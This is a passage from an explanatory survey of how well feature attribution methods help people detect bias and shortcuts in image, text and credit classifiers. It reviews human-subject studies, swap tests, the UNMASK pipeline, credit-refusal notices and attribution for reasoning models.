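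The best method changed with the task. The plain gradient was among the worst on wolves and huskies but tied for first on leaves. No method helped on foxes. An auditor therefore can't treat a method's Utility on one dataset as a fixed property of the method, and the same is true of its success at finding planted tokens.

### Faithfulness and what people learned

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion curve. They found no clear relation, or perhaps a weak negative one. On the two datasets where explanations helped, the least useful methods included some of the most faithful. The methods were about as faithful on the fox dataset as on the others, so low faithfulness doesn't explain why explanations failed to help there. Colin and colleagues call it alarming that a focus on faithfulness seems to come at the expense of usefulness.

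Six methods per dataset are too few to support that conclusion. With so few, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be statistically significant. Even a measured correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.81, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

The Utility scores are noisy too. Each condition had 630 predictions (30 people making 21 each), so its average accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.5 percentage points. On leaves, the gradient scored 2.2 points higher than Grad-CAM, but the standard error of that difference is at least 2.1 points, so much of the order of the methods could be due to chance. The differences on foxes were not significant. Only the wolves and huskies dataset, with six methods, gave a reasonably clear order.

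Two other properties of the heatmaps seemed to predict Utility better. The first was complexity, which Colin and colleagues estimated by how well a heatmap compresses as a JPEG. On wolves and huskies, simpler heatmaps were more useful, and the simplest came from Grad-CAM, which produces a few coarse patches. If detailed heatmaps describe the classifier more exactly but are harder to learn from, this could explain a negative relation between faithfulness and Utility. The pattern on leaves was inconclusive, and complexity didn't explain why the methods failed on foxes.

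The other factor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the heatmaps helped. The study measured similarity with LPIPS, a neural-network score that approximates human judgements. People can see the difference when a heatmap marks snow in one photograph and grass in another, but if it marks the ears of both foxes, they can tell only that the classifier uses the ears, not whether it responds to their shape, size or colour.

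The blurred backgrounds posed the same problem, which could also hide a social bias. If a heatmap marks the cheeks of job applicants, for example, the classifier could be responding to skin tone, make-up or stubble. But the evidence that similarity explains the failures is weaker than the strong correlation suggests, because the correlation pools three datasets and the fox dataset differs from the other two in more than similarity. For example, a different network classified its images.

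*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that attributions are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. The thesis proposes CRAFT, which extracts the concepts a model uses and then estimates the importance of each. A concept such as "pointed ears" would show the auditor what the classifier responds to. Fel shows that methods of this kind implicitly use attribution to estimate importance, so faithfulness would still matter. An unfaithful estimate could rank the wrong concept first.

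### Varying only the correctness

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient differ in faithfulness, but Grad-CAM also produces smooth patches while the plain gradient produces scattered dots. If people learn more from Grad-CAM, either difference could be the reason. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only the correctness of one kind of heatmap.

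One study simulated a classifier that sorts line graphs into Class A and Class B by a feature in one known stretch of the line. In one condition, the heatmap was correct and marked exactly that stretch. In the others, the marked stretch overlapped the correct one by 85%, 70% or 55%. The graphs were artificial, so participants couldn't rely on general knowledge as they might with photographs of animals.

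Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the classifier's actual answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, unlike in the study by Colin and colleagues.

People predicted the classifier's outputs less accurately when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% did not reduce accuracy further, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. This is the most direct evidence that faithfulness helps readers, and it suggests that large errors matter. It doesn't show whether an auditor would benefit from replacing a good method with a slightly better one. She also can't tell where her own method falls on this scale, because 85% overlap with a known answer doesn't convert to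 a comprehensiveness score.

Lower correctness mainly reduced how many people worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants scored well above chance. A company that gives the heatmaps to a single auditor may therefore miss a bias even if the heatmaps are perfectly faithful, because that auditor may not work out how to use them.

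Some participants predicted the classifier accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. This makes Utility a problematic measure of bias detection. Someone may learn to predict "wolf" for certain photographs without realising that the snow is responsible, but an auditor has to name the feature before anyone can fix the model. Baer and colleagues also found that people's accuracy was related to their ratings of the explanations only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so an auditor with a flawed heatmap cannot rely on her sense of having understood the model.

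Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. In one that Baer and colleagues describe, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. That is a reason to avoid badly wrong explanations, but explanations from real attribution methods usually differ from each other much less than correct and deliberately wrong ones do.

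### When people can manage without the heatmap

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested heatmaps on a different task. Participants saw an image with the label a network had chosen and its confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. The images came from ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, or from a set covering 120 dog breeds. The network had mislabeled two-thirds of the images, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the image to fool it.

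The 320 participants without special expertise judged 30 test images each. Some saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. Others saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier, or three similar training images with the same label. Their average accuracy was:

| Extra information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
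|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, although one kind did not depend on the classifier. Heatmaps looked more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how common they are in practice. People with heatmaps then scored up to 88.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Heatmaps still didn't help on dog breeds. Expertise may not solve the problem. Five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM on ImageNet averaged 68.0%, while six who used similar training images averaged 76.7%.

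The study also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores, which reward a heatmap for overlapping a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

These numbers are weak evidence about faithfulness. A heatmap that covers the dog looks plausible even if the classifier used the grass. The correlations also compare images within one method, so they measure whether people do better on images with better-placed heatmaps, not whether they do better with a higher-scoring method. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy, which pushes the correlation towards zero.

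The task also differs from an audit. A person who knows what a lorikeet looks like can reject the label "lorikeet" without knowing which pixels the network used. An auditor can't tell from a comment alone whether a classifier relied on the word "Muslim", so she depends much more on the explanation. The poor results for heatmaps may therefore not carry over to bias detection, and the good results for similar training images may not either. In the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, showing people influential training images did not lead them to reject a model that relied on a shortcut.

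Nguyen and colleagues planned to include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy for people to use. Some of the standard methods may therefore be unhelpful on images, regardless of how faithful they are.

### Asking people to rate bias

Researchers often ask people how good an explanation seems, which is easier than testing what they learn from it. These ratings correlate only weakly with faithfulness metrics. *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) found only limited correlations between people's opinions of three attribution methods and the insertion and deletion scores. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) reports a rather weak correlation between human ratings and another faithfulness metric, ROAD.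 *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that human judgements also agree only weakly with automated metrics for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different result.

People who rate an explanation mostly judge its plausibility, so none of this is evidence that faithful explanations are useless. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, satisfy users more than no explanation does. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that customers like its explanations even if the explanations misrepresent the model.

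Wang and colleagues asked people to judge the bias itself in a small audit of their hate-speech models. They took 48 comments mentioning black or white people, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B, all of them correctly. Six annotators read each comment and decided for themselves whether it was toxic. They then saw either three signed or three unsigned explanations of the model's verdict. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable it was and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The table gives the correlation between the bias ratings and individual unfairness, along with the average interpretability rating:

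| Explanation | Correlation with unfairness | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

The L2 version of input times gradient got the highest rating for interpretability but was the second worst at helping people recognise unfair predictions. Attention got the lowest rating but was the second best at this task. Auditors who chose the explanations they found clearest could easily end up with ones that are poor at revealing unfair predictions.

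This L2 version was also among the best methods when a program used its scores to detect bias. The difference may arise because the program compares the score of "black" across thousands of comments, while a person compares it with the scores of the other words in the same comment. If the score is high for this model but ordinary for the comment, the program would detect it but the reader would not notice it.

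Comprehensiveness predicted the results of the audit in one model and not in the other. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and the correlations in the table is −0.6 with the BERT scores and 0.6 with the Qwen3-4B scores. For sufficiency, counting lower values as better, it is 0.14 with BERT and −0.14 with Qwen3-4B. Six methods are again far too few to establish a relation, and the audit mixed comments from both models, but these results show no sign that the more faithful methods help people more consistently.

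The audit is also too small to settle which explanation is best. With the 48 comments as the sample, the 95% confidence interval for unsigned occlusion's correlation is about 0.17 to 0.64, which includes the correlation for signed occlusion. Four of the six annotators said unsigned explanations helped them more. But among explanations that annotators rated 3 or higher for interpretability, signed occlusion had the higher correlation, at 0.404 against 0.288 for unsigned occlusion.

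A more serious gap is that nobody rated the bias without seeing an explanation. People might guess from the text alone that a model would react to the race mentioned in a comment, for example because the comment repeats a stereotype, and those guesses could also correlate with unfairness. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.433 correlation comes from the explanation. A control group would show this, much as the condition without heatmaps does in the study by Colin and colleagues.

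### Accurate explanations of a proxy

In all these examples, the auditor knows to worry once she sees which feature the model uses. But she may see that the model uses a proxy and still not recognise the bias. A proxy is an unprotected feature, such as a postcode or a university, that is correlated with a protected one.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations in an experiment with 350 people. Participants saw loan applications, each with a model's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time, and made their own predictions. The applications came from a lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender that correlated with repayment, so that models trained on the data would be biased against women. In some conditions, the model and the participants were given the applicant's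 gender. In the others, they were given the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college.

The explanations were bar charts showing how much each displayed feature pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The models were logistic regressions, which add up a separate contribution from each feature and convert the total into a probability. The charts showed those contributions exactly, although they left out some of the less intuitive features. Unfaithful scores therefore can't be the reason participants missed what they did.

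To measure fairness, Goyal and colleagues used gender parity:

parity = (share of women predicted to repay on time) / (share of men predicted to repay on time)

Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time, so its parity was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the model had failed this test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The significant effects were:

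| Comparison | Gender shown: noticed unfairness | Gender shown: parity | University shown: noticed unfairness | University shown: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations or none, before any disclosure | More | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| After disclosing the bias, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| After disclosing the bias and the link to gender, without explanations | – | – | More | No clear change |
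| After disclosing the bias, with explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More | Rose |
| After disclosing the bias and the link to gender, with explanations | – | – | More | Rose |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but not when it had one for university. Participants who saw gender in the chart often wrote that they tried to ignore it. Those who saw a negative bar for a women's college sometimes accepted it as a fact about the college, with comments such as "The applicant didn't go to a good college." They read a correct attribution as a reason to trust the prediction.

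The chart can't reveal this bias by itself. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from the score of anyone who attended a women's college, and that 40% of female applicants and no male applicants did. The model then scores women 0.4 lower on average than otherwise similar men. The chart correctly shows the −1 for each affected applicant, but no attribution for a single prediction includes the 40%, which describes the applicant pool. A swap test wouldn't find the problem either, because the application has no gender to swap. The auditor has to supply the missing information herself, as Goyal and colleagues did by disclosing the link between universities and gender.

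Even noticing the bias didn't make participants' decisions fairer. When the chart showed gender, participants with explanations were more aware of the unfairness than those without. Yet their decisions had lower parity, because they predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. They may have used the charts to justify the model's predictions instead of questioning them. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

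Telling people about the bias undid some of this harm. When people saw university with explanations, parity rose after the disclosure and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But people who had both explanations and disclosures didn't make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. Without explanations, people who learned about the bias and the link between university and gender were more likely to call the model unfair, but the parity of their decisions didn't change significantly, perhaps because they couldn't tell which predictions to overrule.

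These results concern people who make decisions with a model's help. An auditor, by contrast, only has to report the problem and can look at many more than ten applicants. Awareness of the unfairness is the more relevant outcome for her, and accurate explanations did help people notice unfairness involving gender. Goyal and colleagues did not vary faithfulness, so they can't show whether a less faithful explanation would have helped less. They do show that perfect accuracy about the displayed features isn't enough.

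One response is to explain the bias instead of the prediction. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a chart that shows how much each feature contributes to the difference between groups. It starts from an unfairness score S, such as the difference between two groups in how often the model's positive predictions are correct. The method then shuffles feature j among the people in the data, recomputes the score, and repeats this K times:

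contribution of feature j = S − (1/K) × Σ Sₖⱼ

Here Sₖⱼ is the unfairness score after the k-th shuffle. Suppose a model's recommendations to deny parole turn out to be right for 70% of white candidates but only 55% of black candidates, so S is 15 points. If shuffling the candidates' postcodes reduces the gap to 5 points on average, postcode contributes 10 points. Unlike an ordinary attribution, this method uses data about both groups, so it can expose a proxy such as postcode even if the auditor hasn't guessed that it is linked to race.

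The experiment by Daish and colleagues is much less convincing than the idea. 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus a fairness chart. The average gap between their accuracy for black and white candidates was 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart added. But they judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer answers. Participants were right about 60% of the time overall. Someone with 60% accuracy for both races would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 candidates, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

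Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect the results. The calculation suggests that they would affect at least this measure, because chance alone would produce a similar fall. The study also simulated the advice and charts without a real model, so there was no model for the charts to represent faithfully. A better test would use the same number of candidates in each condition and compute the charts from a model with a known proxy.

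## Choosing an explanation method for a bias audit

An auditor who suspects a particular feature and can change it often doesn't need an explanation. She can change the feature, rerun the model and see whether the output changes. Attribution methods are worth comparing only for work that this test can't do, or can't do efficiently. How much of that work there is depends on the audit task.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

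If the suspected feature is a hospital tag or the word "Muslim", the auditor needs only two runs per input, one with the feature and one with it removed or replaced. A numerical feature such as age is harder to test, because the model's output may change for some values and not for others. Bilodeau and colleagues give a procedure for this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The auditor picks n random values from the range she cares about, runs the model on each while holding everything else fixed, and concludes that the model uses the feature if the output changes at least once.

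A model that ignores the feature can't trigger a false alarm, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity depends on how abruptly the output can change:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change that matters, and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. Roughly, a bump of height ε needs a width of at least ε/L to rise and at least ε/L to fall, so it takes up at least a fraction 2ε/(Lδ) of the range.

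Suppose an applicant is 40, and the auditor wants to know whether the bank's model would treat her differently at any age up to 50. The risk score can't change by more than 0.1 per year of age, and a change of 0.05 would matter. Each random age then has at least a 2 × 0.05/(0.1 × 10) = 10% chance of exposing the dependence. The auditor has at least a 90% chance of finding it with 22 runs, and at least a 99% chance with 44.

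The auditor rarely knows L for a neural network, though, and the steeper the model is, the narrower the bumps her runs can miss. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, even if the model is fairly smooth. She would normally erase the whole watermark instead, which takes one extra run per image but tests only one way the watermark could change.

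The direct test also needs a realistic version of the input without the feature. Such a version is easy to make when the feature is a tag in an empty corner, harder when it is a blurred background, and very hard when it is a dialect, because rewriting a comment in another dialect changes most of its words. Attributions can still provide evidence in such cases if the auditor has checked that the attribution method works on a similar problem.

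### Comparing candidate models

A company that wants the fairest of several classifiers can also measure fairness directly. Wang and colleagues compared this with choosing by attributions. Their candidates were seven versions of each fine-tuned classifier (the original and six debiased ones) and four ways of prompting each language model. For each candidate, they averaged the unsigned attribution on group words over a validation set of 500 comments (200 for religion). They then checked whether this average ranked the candidates in the same order as their individual unfairness on a separate test set.

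The baseline method was to swap the group words in the validation comments and measure individual unfairness directly. For the language models, this ranked the candidates in exactly the right order. Some attribution methods occasionally did well, such as the L2 norm of the gradient for race and religion on BERT, but none matched the baseline consistently. The baseline was also consistently better at putting the fairest model near the top, as measured by the reciprocal of that model's rank (½ if it was ranked second).

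The baseline has an advantage because it is the same measurement as the target, taken on different comments, but the company can use that measurement too. Swapping a word usually takes less computation than producing an attribution, so the company has little reason to rank models by attributions if it can do the swap.

Neither attributions nor validation-set error rates predicted group unfairness, measured as differences in error rates between groups on the test set, better than chance. Small samples could explain why the validation error rates failed. If a validation set has 200 harmless comments about each of two groups and a classifier flags 10% of them, the gap between the two false positive rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Five of the seven BERT versions had a gap smaller than that for race on the main test set. A company that cares about error rates therefore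 needs many more labelled comments, and a better attribution method would not replace them.

### Screening predictions

An auditor who wants to find the unfair decisions among many comments can also use swaps. The fairness correlation uses the swap result as the right answer, so an attribution can at best reproduce that result. With two groups, a swap requires one extra run per comment.

Attributions are more useful when swapping words is difficult. There may be dozens of groups, and swapping needs a separate run for each, while one gradient computation covers them all. The list of words to swap may also be incomplete. If only the pronouns are swapped, "He is a devoted father" becomes "She is a devoted father", which tests the classifier's response to an odd sentence. An attribution on "He" doesn't change the sentence, and pronouns alone were enough in Wang and colleagues' test of gender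 bias.

The methods differ greatly in running cost. Wang and colleagues timed them on H100 graphics processors, one comment at a time:

| Method | BERT, seconds per comment | Qwen3-4B, seconds per comment | Qwen3-4B, days per million comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.237 | 2.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.027 | 0.323 | 3.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 1.374 | 15.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 1.784 | 20.6 |
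| Occlusion | 0.330 | 4.204 | 48.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, the L2 norm of the gradient is clearly the better choice, since it detected race bias slightly better than occlusion and took about one-eighteenth of the time. On BERT, occlusion was the better detector, and at 0.330 seconds per comment it is fast enough for most audits. The occlusion times assume that the auditor masks every word in turn. An auditor who needs scores only for the group words can mask just those, which takes one extra run for each.

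Another option is to ask a language model which decisions look biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's verdicts on comments that mention race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, the judge said yes or no. In another, it picked the five words that most influenced the verdict, and the verdict counted as biased if a group word was among them. The last column follows from the others:

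| Screen | Comments flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Share of all unfairness in flagged comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | under 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient, L2 norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

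GPT-OSS-120B's yes-or-no answers flagged comments that were more unfair than average but missed most of the unfairness. Picking words worked better, though flagging half of the comments at random would have caught about 50% of the unfairness. Both judges are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so a newer one might do better. But any judge that only reads the text has to infer how the classifier would react to another group, while the gradient depends on the classifier itself.

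### Discovering an unknown shortcut

Explanations could help most when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular shortcut and so has nothing to swap. However, people reading heatmaps also did worst in this situation. For text, *UNMASK* generates many possible shortcuts and tests them directly, without using attributions.

The pipeline starts with 5,000 training texts. A language model reads them in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that checks whether a text matches, such as whether it contains "never", "no" or "not". The pipeline can then run this code to find every matching text without using a language model again.

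A cleaning stage then removes near-duplicates. A second language model checks whether each line of code matches its description, and faulty lines are rewritten. The pipeline next tests each pattern for an association with a label in one part of the labelled data, and keeps the pattern only if the association reappears in another part. It selects the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

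The screening step described earlier is the first to involve the classifier under audit. It checks whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on texts where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. Finally, a language model edits real texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

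*UNMASK* applied this to classifiers of sentence pairs, which decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and to classifiers of toxic comments:

| Stage | Sentence pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after removing similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Left after checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| Left after merging patterns that match the same texts | 172 | 223 |
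| Selected by the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| Passed screening, BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The sentence-pair results include shortcuts that researchers had previously found by hand. Removing a large overlap in wording lowered BERT's probability of "implies" by an average of 15 percentage points, and removing negation words lowered its probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. The pattern most strongly associated with a label was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. It failed the final test on both models. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it, as *UNMASK* concludes from this result, but this pattern is a poor example. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation words, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions,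 so the test may have had too few texts.

For toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained names of social groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's annotators had marked. The pipeline found these six without a list of groups, but it missed men and women. The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults, so an auditor who started from simple word counts would not have found any of the groups.

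The effect sizes are harder to interpret because, by default, the pipeline removes all the selected patterns in a text together. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 43 percentage points, but some of that fall may come from deleting an insult in the same text. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still passed on BERT. The strongest was a set of derogatory words such as "idiot", which are legitimate evidence of toxicity, so the auditor still has to decide which of the confirmed features the model should ignore.

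Sentiment classifiers provided a useful check. The statistical tests selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test. An edit that keeps a review positive has to replace "excellent" with other praise, so a classifier that understands the replacement shouldn't change its answer.

*UNMASK* also retrained BERT's final layer on groups of comments balanced by the nine patterns. Accuracy on the group where BERT did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patterns were single words that had passed the same statistical tests. With another retraining method, the single words did better. None of these comparisons used attributions to suggest patterns, so they don't show whether using attributions would have revealed more or fewer shortcuts.

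The approach needs labelled training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and patterns that can be written in a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on tone or topic. To look for such shortcuts, an auditor could still read attributions on the model's mistakes, note anything suspicious and test each suspicion by editing the text. An unfaithful attribution can then make her run useless tests or miss a clue, but it can't by itself make her report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

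### Trying out methods on a planted shortcut

When an auditor does need attributions, she can test the candidate methods before relying on them. The most direct test uses the audited model. If she can swap some group words but not others, she can use the swaps that work to measure unfairness on a few hundred comments, then check which method's scores correlate best with it. With 200 comments, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, or more if a few comments account for most of the unfairness.

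If no swap is possible, the auditor can plant a shortcut. She trains two models with the same architecture on similar datasets, only one of which contains a planted feature that predicts the label. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one. For example, a personal name resembles a religious word more than an invented token does, and a patch of blur resembles a soft background more than a bright tag does.

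She then adds the feature to new inputs and checks that it changes the first model's answers but not the second's. She runs every candidate method on both models, with the exact baseline, pooling and number of samples that she plans to use in the audit. A good method ranks the feature highly for the first model but not for the second. She can repeat the test with a weaker link between feature and label to see how strong a shortcut has to be for the method to detect it, and with new random seeds to see how much the ranking varies by chance.

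The method that does best in a pilot may still fail in the real audit. The best method can change with the architecture, as it did between the LSTM and BERT in the shortcut tests and between BERT and Qwen3-4B in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Using the same architecture only reduces this problem, because a real bias is usually weaker than a planted feature that reveals the label. Even closely related models can rely on different features. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa did not use. A pilot is more useful for eliminating methods that can't find even an easy shortcut than for choosing between two that can.

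### When the stated reasons must be the real ones

Some uses of explanations other than finding bias require faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues discuss one example, the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but these requirements still apply.

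Notices that give applicants the reasons for a credit refusal are meant partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and blame a short credit history. Notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances next time. A notice with false reasons serves neither purpose, even if the attribution method that produced it is excellent at ranking unfair decisions for an auditor.

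The lender still has to decide what a faithful reason is. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors and computing Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant. The notice then lists the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while two other factors act independently:

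| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the bank's record of her credit use was wrong, she would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Improving only one of them would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

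Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice partly supports each ranking but doesn't settle the choice between them. The purpose is a clearer guide to the baseline, which should be an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice explains why the rejected applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. A lender that defends its notices by citing a high score on a standard faithfulness metric therefore also has to show that the metric tests the claim in the notice.

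### Can a method succeed for the wrong reason?

Someone could object that choosing methods by how well they find bias is risky for auditors too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that good results on a set of examples can hide a faulty mechanism. They imagine a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. It could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. It is impossible to tell which from the training data.

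An attribution method can have the same problem. If its score for "black" mainly reflects how unsure the classifier is, the method can get a good fairness correlation without measuring the word's influence. It would then miss bias in a classifier that is unfair and confident. On this view, the auditor should require faithfulness before considering the task score.

The standard faithfulness metrics are not a good defence against this danger. On Wang and colleagues' ordinary BERT, attention, the L2 gradient and L2 Integrated Gradients had almost the same comprehensiveness, but only the L2 gradient stayed reliable on the models trained to hide their reliance on group words. An auditor could not have used comprehensiveness to decide which of the three to trust, but could have used a harder version of the detection test.

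Other checks can target the suspected flaw. If a method's scores only reflect the classifier's uncertainty, they should be high for a neutral word in the same comments as well as for "black". An auditor can also use the attributions to predict where swapping the word will change the classifier's output most in a new dataset, then make the swaps to test the predictions. Lee and colleagues want claims about models to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and these checks partly meet all three criteria. They test a kind of faithfulness, but only for the word and the change being audited.

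### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which Wang and colleagues left out, write out their reasoning between the input and the answer. An auditor who finds that a refusal depends on the sentence "this applicant seems unreliable" in that reasoning still has to find out whether the applicant's name led the model to write the sentence.

Several methods from 2026 address this. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, then traces these contributions from the input to the answer, including through the reasoning. *DeltaTrace* (2026) measures how much masking selected words in the prompt changes the score of a fixed response, and divides that change among the words. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split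 the reasoning into units and estimate how much each one affects the text that follows. Their method needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of runs grows linearly with the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its attributions were more faithful than those of the alternatives, as measured by perturbation curves. This advantage may or may not carry over to finding bias.

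*DeltaTrace* holds the response fixed, which also leaves out part of the auditor's question. With a different name in the application, the model might have written different reasoning and reached a different decision. To test that, she has to change the name and have the model generate a new response. Its answers may vary between attempts, so she needs many of them. If the model approves 60% of the time with one name and 50% with another, she needs nearly 400 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
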